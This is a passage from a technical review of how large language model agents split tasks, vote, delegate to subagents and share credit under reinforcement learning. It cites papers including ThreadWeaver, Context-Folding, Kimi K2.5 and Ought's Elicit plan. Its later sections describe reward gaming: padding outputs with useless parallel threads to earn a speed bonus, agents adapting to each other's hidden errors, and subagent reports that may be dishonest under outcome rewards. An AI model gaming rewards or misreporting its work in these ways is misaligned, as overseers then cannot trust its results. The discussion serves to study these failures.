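*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this kind of problem as a shared failure that changes the error rate of all nine voters at once. Suppose each voter is normally wrong 10% of the time, but a shared failure, which happens in 5% of cases, raises this to 70%. The majority is then wrong 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.09% without shared failures. Adding voters of the same kind can't bring the error below about 5%, because the majority is almost always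 wrong when the shared failure occurs.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, where red and blue checkers on a narrow strip have to swap sides. They put the strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per call and voted with k = 3. They compared this with their own method, LEAD. The table gives the share of puzzles GPT-5.2 solved.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move (%) | With voting (%) | LEAD (%) |
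|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Voting solved nearly all puzzles with 16 checkers and none with 15, so length wasn't the main obstacle. The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board, for example by adding a checker to a long row of the same colour.

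LEAD accepts a move if all the first votes agree. If they don't, it has the model generate eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote on the disputed move across these longer outputs. The context from earlier moves can help. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in half of the samples that started at that move, but in all of those that started two moves earlier. The extra outputs made LEAD use about five times as many tokens as voting alone for most puzzle sizes, and 21 times as many with 17 checkers. LEAD wasn't always better. With Qwen3-235B and 14 checkers, it solved 84% of puzzles, while voting alone solved 100%.

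This is good evidence against voting alone, but it isn't a full test of MAKER, because the voting method had no rule for discarding malformed outputs. MAKER's check for missing disks, adapted to count checkers, would have rejected many of the miscopied boards. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to make them easier to copy. They also found that different models struggle with different moves, so votes from a mixture of models might be closer to independent.

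### How finely to split

Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, advised developers to plan recurring tasks by hand because models planned poorly. They suggested starting with the smallest pieces and testing which ones to combine, and cited evidence that putting several tasks in one prompt can improve performance on all of them.

Anchan and Sen (2026) describe the trade-off mathematically in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A single agent keeps everything it has read in its context, so its error rate rises as it works. A fresh agent starts with a short input, but the summary it receives may be missing information. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. With their illustrative parameters and no voting, the chances of getting the whole ledger right are as follows.

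| Transactions | One agent for all (%) | New agent every five (%) | New agent every one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 94 | 88 |
| 20 | 57 | 71 | 56 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 16 | 5 |

Splitting a task helps only because an agent's accuracy depends on how much it has read, and each handover can lose information. In the Tower of Hanoi, a handover loses almost nothing, because the next agent needs only the current position and the last move. The puzzle is therefore unusually well suited to very small steps.

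Anchan and Sen also tried a real version of the ledger task with one model. They measured how its accuracy fell with longer inputs and how much was lost at each handover. From these measurements, they predicted that agents handling five steps each would start to beat a single agent at 10 steps. The split system did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They didn't test tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted turning point is untested.

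How a task is split can matter more than the number of calls. Anchan and Sen cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert-designed split raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5, while frameworks that arranged the agents automatically failed on it. On most other tasks, sampling one model several times and voting beat those frameworks, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

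Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to remove the human planner. In a small experiment on multiplication, calls to GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system could split the simpler problems again in the same way, up to five levels deep. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it did not learn from bad splits.

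## Training models to divide the work themselves

MAKER's fixed script depended on people knowing every step of the puzzle in advance. When nobody knows the steps, a model can decide as it works which tasks to delegate and how many helpers to use, and training can improve those decisions.

### What training can change

Suppose the hundred long documents in the earlier example are contracts, and a model has to find out which ones a company can cancel this year. Training could change four parts of the process:

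- The decision to split: whether to read everything in one call or hand contracts out, and how many go to each call.
- The wording of subtasks: for example, "summarise this contract" or "find the notice period and the end date".
- The subagents: the model calls that each receive one subtask and return a result.
- The merging: how the results become one answer.

Training only the subagents produces the trained readers described earlier. A model learns to divide the work when training changes the first two parts, although many systems train all four at once.

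For the coordinating model, calling a subagent is much like using a tool, since it writes a request and reads the result. But a subagent has to interpret its instructions, and training can change how it does so, whereas a calculator stays the same. Repeated sampling also uses several calls, but each gets the same question, so they may all follow the same bad idea. Subagents can each be given a different part of the problem.

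### Parallel threads in one model

In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to divide its search in Countdown, the number game described earlier. At any point, the model can write a spawn command containing a list of messages. Each message starts a child thread, a fresh call to the same model that receives only that message. The children search different possibilities at the same time. Each ends with a join command that returns a solution if it found one, and the parent continues without the failed attempts in its context.

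The model had 228 million parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens. It first imitated 500,000 searches written by a solver program, then trained with GRPO using a reward for correct solutions. The updates covered both parent and child threads.

Reinforcement learning raised the parallel model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. A similar model that wrote its whole search as one trace reached 60.0% after the same kind of training. Both models had context windows of the same size, but the parallel model could use more tokens in total because each thread had its own window.

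Pan and colleagues also compared the two designs before reinforcement learning, using equal numbers of tokens. With about 20,000 tokens per problem, the parallel model solved 80.1%, while a majority vote over seven single traces solved 66.6%. Even a perfect checker choosing among eight single traces would have reached only 68.4%. But the parallel model did worse below about 4,000 tokens, because it used some of its tokens to manage threads.

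Reinforcement learning raised the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. When Pan and colleagues made the model use ten threads, its accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after. So the model had learned to search more widely, but it hadn't become noticeably better at choosing what to search.

*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-8B, a model that already wrote long traces, to reason in parallel threads. The model writes a numbered outline of independent subtasks, and software starts one thread per item. Each thread sees the text up to the outline but not the other threads. The model then continues from the joined text of all the threads. This saves time but doesn't shorten the context, because the threads' full text stays in it.

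Qwen first learned to imitate 959 of its own traces, which GPT-5 had rewritten into the parallel format. It then trained on 17,491 of its own correct parallel traces, as in STaR, and finally with a variant of GRPO. Each stage trained all of Qwen's weights.

ThreadWeaver is designed to be faster without losing accuracy. It averaged 71.9% on six mathematics tests, against 72.2% for the same model trained to write single traces. Lian and colleagues measured speed by the longest chain of tokens that the model had to write one after another. By this measure, it was 1.22 times as fast on average, ranging from 1.03 times on AIME 2025 to 1.53 times on Minerva. Measured in seconds on 50 MATH problems, with four processors instead of one, it was 1.14 times as fast. The speedup may be limited because many competition problems have few parts that a model can work on independently.

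ThreadWeaver also scored 79.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.8% for Multiverse and 19.4% for Parallel-R1, two other systems with parallel threads. These scores are weak evidence of how well the systems divide problems, because the systems started from different base models and Parallel-R1 wrote much shorter traces.

### Side tasks that fold into a summary

An agent that searches the web or repairs software fills its context with pages and test output. To keep the context small, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave a 36-billion-parameter model two tools. The branch tool opens a side task with written instructions. The return tool ends the side task with a message, and software then deletes the steps in between, leaving only the message. A branch starts with the main thread's context, so it has more information about the task than a child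 thread in Countdown does. Branches run one at a time and cannot open branches of their own.

One model writes both the main thread and the branches, and is trained in both roles. The table compares this agent with two others built on the same model. BrowseComp-Plus pairs difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of software repair tasks. The folding and summarising agents could read about 32,000 tokens at a time.

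| Agent | Training | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SWE-Bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context of 327,000 tokens | None | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| One context of 327,000 tokens | GRPO | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summarises whenever its context is full | None | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Summarises whenever its context is full | GRPO | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding | None | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folding | GRPO | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding | GRPO with penalties | 62.0 | 58.0 |

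Folding clearly beat one long context on the research questions, but its lead on software repair was 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500. The penalties raised the research score by 5.3 points, which is eight more correct answers on a test of only 150 questions.

The penalties address two faults that Sun and colleagues saw when they rewarded only the final result. The agent did too much work in the main thread, and it often failed to return from a branch when the subtask was done. They therefore subtracted from the reward of particular tokens:

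- 1 from main-thread tokens once the main thread fills half of the allowed context, except in turns that open a branch.
- 0.2 from every token in a branch that strays from its instructions, as judged by a fixed model, GPT-5-nano.
- 1 from the tokens of a failed tool call.

The formula then limits each token's reward to between 0 and 1. If half of the runs in a group succeed, an ordinary token in a successful run has an advantage of +1, one in a straying branch has +0.6, and one in an overlong main thread has −1. Every token in a failed run has −1, with or without a penalty, so the penalties only affect advantages in successful runs.

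The trained agent also handled longer tasks than those it had trained on. It had trained with at most ten branches, but it opened 32.6 on average when Sun and colleagues combined 50 easy questions into one task. Letting branches run in parallel did not help, perhaps because each finding in these questions determines what to look for next. The parallel version read more web pages (110 against 80) but scored 61.3%.

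A summary also changes what the agent sees afterwards, so updating the model changes both its actions and its future inputs. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, argue that ordinary training ignores this. They calculate separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, and add another loss that keeps the agent's behaviour with the shortened context close to its behaviour with the full context. They report stable training and a 5.19-fold speedup.

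### Recursive calls on a long input

Recursive Language Models, which MIT researchers introduced in 2025, are designed for inputs too long to read in one call. Software stores the input as a variable in a Python environment. The main model, called the root, writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and call a language model on the pieces, so it doesn't read the whole input itself. With the hundred contracts, the root might search for the word "terminate", send each matching passage to a separate call and sort the dates that come back.

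The basic design does not change the models' weights. In one version, GPT-5 was the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the pieces. The designers reported that such systems could handle inputs about a hundred times longer than the model's context window. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 recorded runs of a larger model, and reported that its results improved by 28.3% on average. This training focused on the root's job of writing code and launching calls. Because the small model was trained to imitate the larger one, it got no reward for finding a better way to divide the work than the larger model had used.

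### A trained coordinator with frozen helpers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, in January 2026. In its agent swarm mode, a coordinator can create up to 100 subagents and run them in parallel. Reinforcement learning trains only the coordinator. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and training treats their replies like the output of any other tool.

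The coordinator's reward has three parts: one for the quality of the result, one for creating subagents and one for subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot AI reduced the last two to zero during training, so only the result counted by the end. The company measured time by adding the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest subagent in each round. If three subagents split 30 steps equally, they add 10 to the total, but if one of them takes 28, they add 28.

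Moonshot AI reported that the swarm raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 60.6% to 78.4%, and that it finished some tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. But a swarm can use many more tokens than one agent, so the way it divides the work may not explain the whole gain in score.

### Frozen models and evolving code

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategist*, leave every model frozen and improve the program that calls them. Three small Qwen3 models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answer the questions. GPT-6 writes the programs, which specify what to ask, in what order and of which model. For each new kind of task, the system repeats four steps:

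1. Search a shared library for programs that worked on similar tasks, plus some from other fields.
2. Have GPT-6 write five candidates. At least one must be new, one must build on an existing program, and one must reuse an existing program with new prompts.
3. Run the candidates on sample questions, and show GPT-6 the traces and scores.
4. Store the programs in the library, without their prompts, along with their accuracy, cost and notes on when they work.

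One of the resulting programs recommends products. It builds a profile of each user with model calls that need little compute, and runs a debate among several calls only for users whose preferences have changed. GPT-6 designed this division of work, and anyone who can read Python can inspect or edit it.

Lu and colleagues report that their method won on 24 of 30 benchmarks against the best of 108 baseline configurations, which they chose using separate training questions. A win can come from lower cost alone, and average accuracy was almost the same, 74.7% against 74.0%. The clearer gain was a 39% reduction in cost. This figure includes the small models' tokens but not GPT-6's work on the programs, so the method saves money overall only if developers use a program often enough.

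The system chose each winner by its score on a hidden set of questions, where the winners beat the baseline by an average of 4.3 points. On the final test questions, the lead fell to 0.7 points. Lu and colleagues point out that part of the first lead was luck, as one would expect after choosing the best of many candidates.

The library seems to matter a great deal. On ten benchmarks, accuracy averaged 78.7% with it and 65.4% without it, though four benchmarks account for over 90% of the difference. The programs also worked unchanged with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. On GPT-5, they beat the baseline on seven of ten benchmarks, partly because some older methods produced malformed answers there.

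### Credit among several agents

Suppose a coordinator with three helpers, A, B and C, succeeds 60% of the time. To find out what each helper contributes, a developer replaces the helpers one at a time with a simple default, such as a call that returns nothing.

| Helper replaced | Team's success rate | Helper's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| A | 20% | 40 points |
| B | 55% | 5 points |
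| C | 60% | 0 points |

A shared reward does not distinguish between the three helpers. Under GRPO, every token they produce gets an advantage of +0.82 when the team succeeds and −1.22 when it fails. ThreadWeaver also uses one advantage for all of its threads.

Lian and colleagues call the shared advantage mathematically justified. The usual argument is that a run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient applies the same reward to every term. This gives the right update on average. If nothing agent C writes affects the result, the updates for and against its outputs cancel over many runs. In any one group of runs, though, training reinforces whatever C happened to write when the other agents succeeded. This noise grows as more agents contribute to the result.

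Rewarding each helper by its measured contribution reduces the noise but requires many extra runs. With 1,200 runs of the full team and 1,200 with B replaced, the standard error of B's contribution is 2 points, barely small enough to distinguish a 5-point contribution from zero. Measuring all three helpers this accurately takes 4,800 runs. The contributions would also change whenever training changed a helper, so the developer would have to keep measuring them.

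Replacing one helper at a time can also miss a contribution if B and C do much the same work, because either can cover for the other. Suppose that replacing both lowers success by 30 points, to 30%. The table would still list their contributions as 5 and 0. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for this by averaging a helper's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Calculating it exactly requires the success rate of every possible combination of helpers, which means 8 rates for three helpers and 1,024 for ten.

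Training fewer parts takes less compute. Kimi K2.5 freezes its subagents, so there is no need to work out whether the coordinator or a subagent was responsible for a success during training. However, the subagents don't learn from the team's results, and the coordinator can still be penalized when it gives a good instruction but gets a bad reply. Context-Folding instead adds local penalties, which need no extra runs but depend on the designers' idea of good teamwork and on a grader that can make mistakes.

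In their January 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues name assigning credit across tokens, tool calls, skills and memory updates as a core open problem. They add that agents should be able to carry what they learn this way across a long series of tasks. Existing methods assign credit more finely but only work in particular environments, and Liu and colleagues describe credit assignment within a group of agents as "poorly understood". The September revision still lists both problems.

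The newer systems address parts of this, but none assigns credit across all four levels at once. *FoldAct*, which appeared a month before the survey, deals with one kind of memory update by separating the training signals for summaries and actions. Kimi K2.5 avoids assigning credit between agents by training only one of them. *Strategist* carries skills from task to task and records how well each program did, but a program's score also depends on its prompts and on any older programs it calls.

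### Three ways for learned division to fail

A model may never learn to split tasks. Suppose it solves 40% of tasks alone but only 30% when it splits them, because it still writes poor instructions. An outcome reward then makes splitting rarer, even if practice would have raised the 30% to 60%. Moonshot AI calls this serial collapse and tries to prevent it with a temporary reward for creating subagents. The folding agent had a related problem. Under plain GRPO, its main thread on the research questions grew from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300, and it finished fewer tasks within its limits. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 7,800 tokens.

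Rewarding a model for splitting can cause the opposite problem. In ThreadWeaver, a correct answer earns a speed bonus of

min(0.5 × (1 − longest chain / total tokens), 0.2)

If the longest chain is 8,000 tokens and the total is 10,000, the bonus is 0.1. Adding a useless parallel thread of 6,000 tokens raises the total to 16,000 and the bonus to its maximum of 0.2, even though the answer doesn't arrive any sooner.

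Something like this seems to have happened when Lian and colleagues used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. If all eight outputs in a group are right, their rewards differ only in the bonuses, and the division magnifies even tiny differences. If half earn 1.10 and half earn 1.12, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for wrong and right answers in an evenly split group. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the division looked more parallel but was slower and less accurate than the one trained without it. It generated 30,100 tokens per problem, with a longest chain of 18,700, and its accuracy was 74.8%. The model trained without the division generated 21,100 tokens, with a longest chain of 16,900, and its accuracy was 79.9%.

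Agents can also adapt to one another's faults. Suppose the subagents always report the end date of a contract one month late, and the coordinator learns to subtract a month. The final answers are right, so the shared reward reinforces both habits. If the developer later replaces the subagents with accurate ones, every answer will be a month early. Freezing the subagents doesn't prevent this, because the coordinator can still adapt to their faults. Training with several different subagents would make such habits less useful, and checking each subagent's reports separately would expose the error, but both take extra work.

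### Supervising the process instead

Checking each part separately is central to an older proposal from Ought, the machine learning lab that built the research assistant Elicit. In *The Plan for Elicit* (2022), Ought says it trains models "by supervising reasoning processes, not outcomes". The lab studied how researchers review literature and divided the work into about ten subtasks, such as ranking papers, summarising abstracts and extracting sample sizes. It then improved the subtasks one by one and generally avoided training the whole chain on its final results.

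One subtask was to answer a user's question in a single sentence based on a paper's abstract. GPT-3, prompted with examples, often wrote irrelevant sentences or made up claims. Fine-tuning made the sentences more relevant but at first led to more invented claims. After several rounds with better data, the model invented fewer claims without becoming less relevant, but it still invented some. Ought found this problem because it checked the sentences against the abstracts. Rewarding only the finished review might not have exposed it when the overall conclusion was right.

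Ought gives two main reasons for its approach. The first is that long-term questions, such as the effects of a policy decades from now, have no outcome available to train on. The second is that Ought expects systems built this way to avoid some of the risks of end-to-end training, in which a model may find ways to earn the reward that its developers didn't intend. If calls receive only their own subtasks, people can see what information each one had and replace any that do badly.

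End-to-end training needs only a checker for the final result, and it can find ways to divide the work that nobody planned. It also lets the parts adapt to each other. For example, a subagent can learn to report exactly what the coordinator needs. But developers then have less reason to trust the messages between the parts. An outcome reward does not guarantee that a subagent's report is honest or complete, just as it does not guarantee this for a reasoning trace.

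Ought's approach gives up some of that flexibility. People have to recognise good work on every subtask, and even then the overall result may be poor if the task was divided badly. Small errors can also add up, which Ought planned to control with checks between steps. Its plan reports about 1,500 monthly users but doesn't include a comparison with a system trained end to end, so it doesn't show how much performance the approach loses.

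Ought also wanted Elicit to propose its own ways of dividing a task. Asked how caffeine affects longevity, Elicit might suggest finding 1,000 papers, keeping those published after 2015 and then selecting randomised trials with at least 100 participants. The researcher could change any of these steps before or after seeing the results. In Ought's plan, a person who understands the subject judges whether a division is good, whereas end-to-end training judges it by how much reward the final answers earn.

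Ought recognised that it could compete only if new workflows were almost effortless to build, but in 2022 each new subtask still took a lot of human labour. *Strategist* now automates much of that work and produces programs that people can read, but it selects them by measured accuracy and cost, with no human check on whether the steps make sense.
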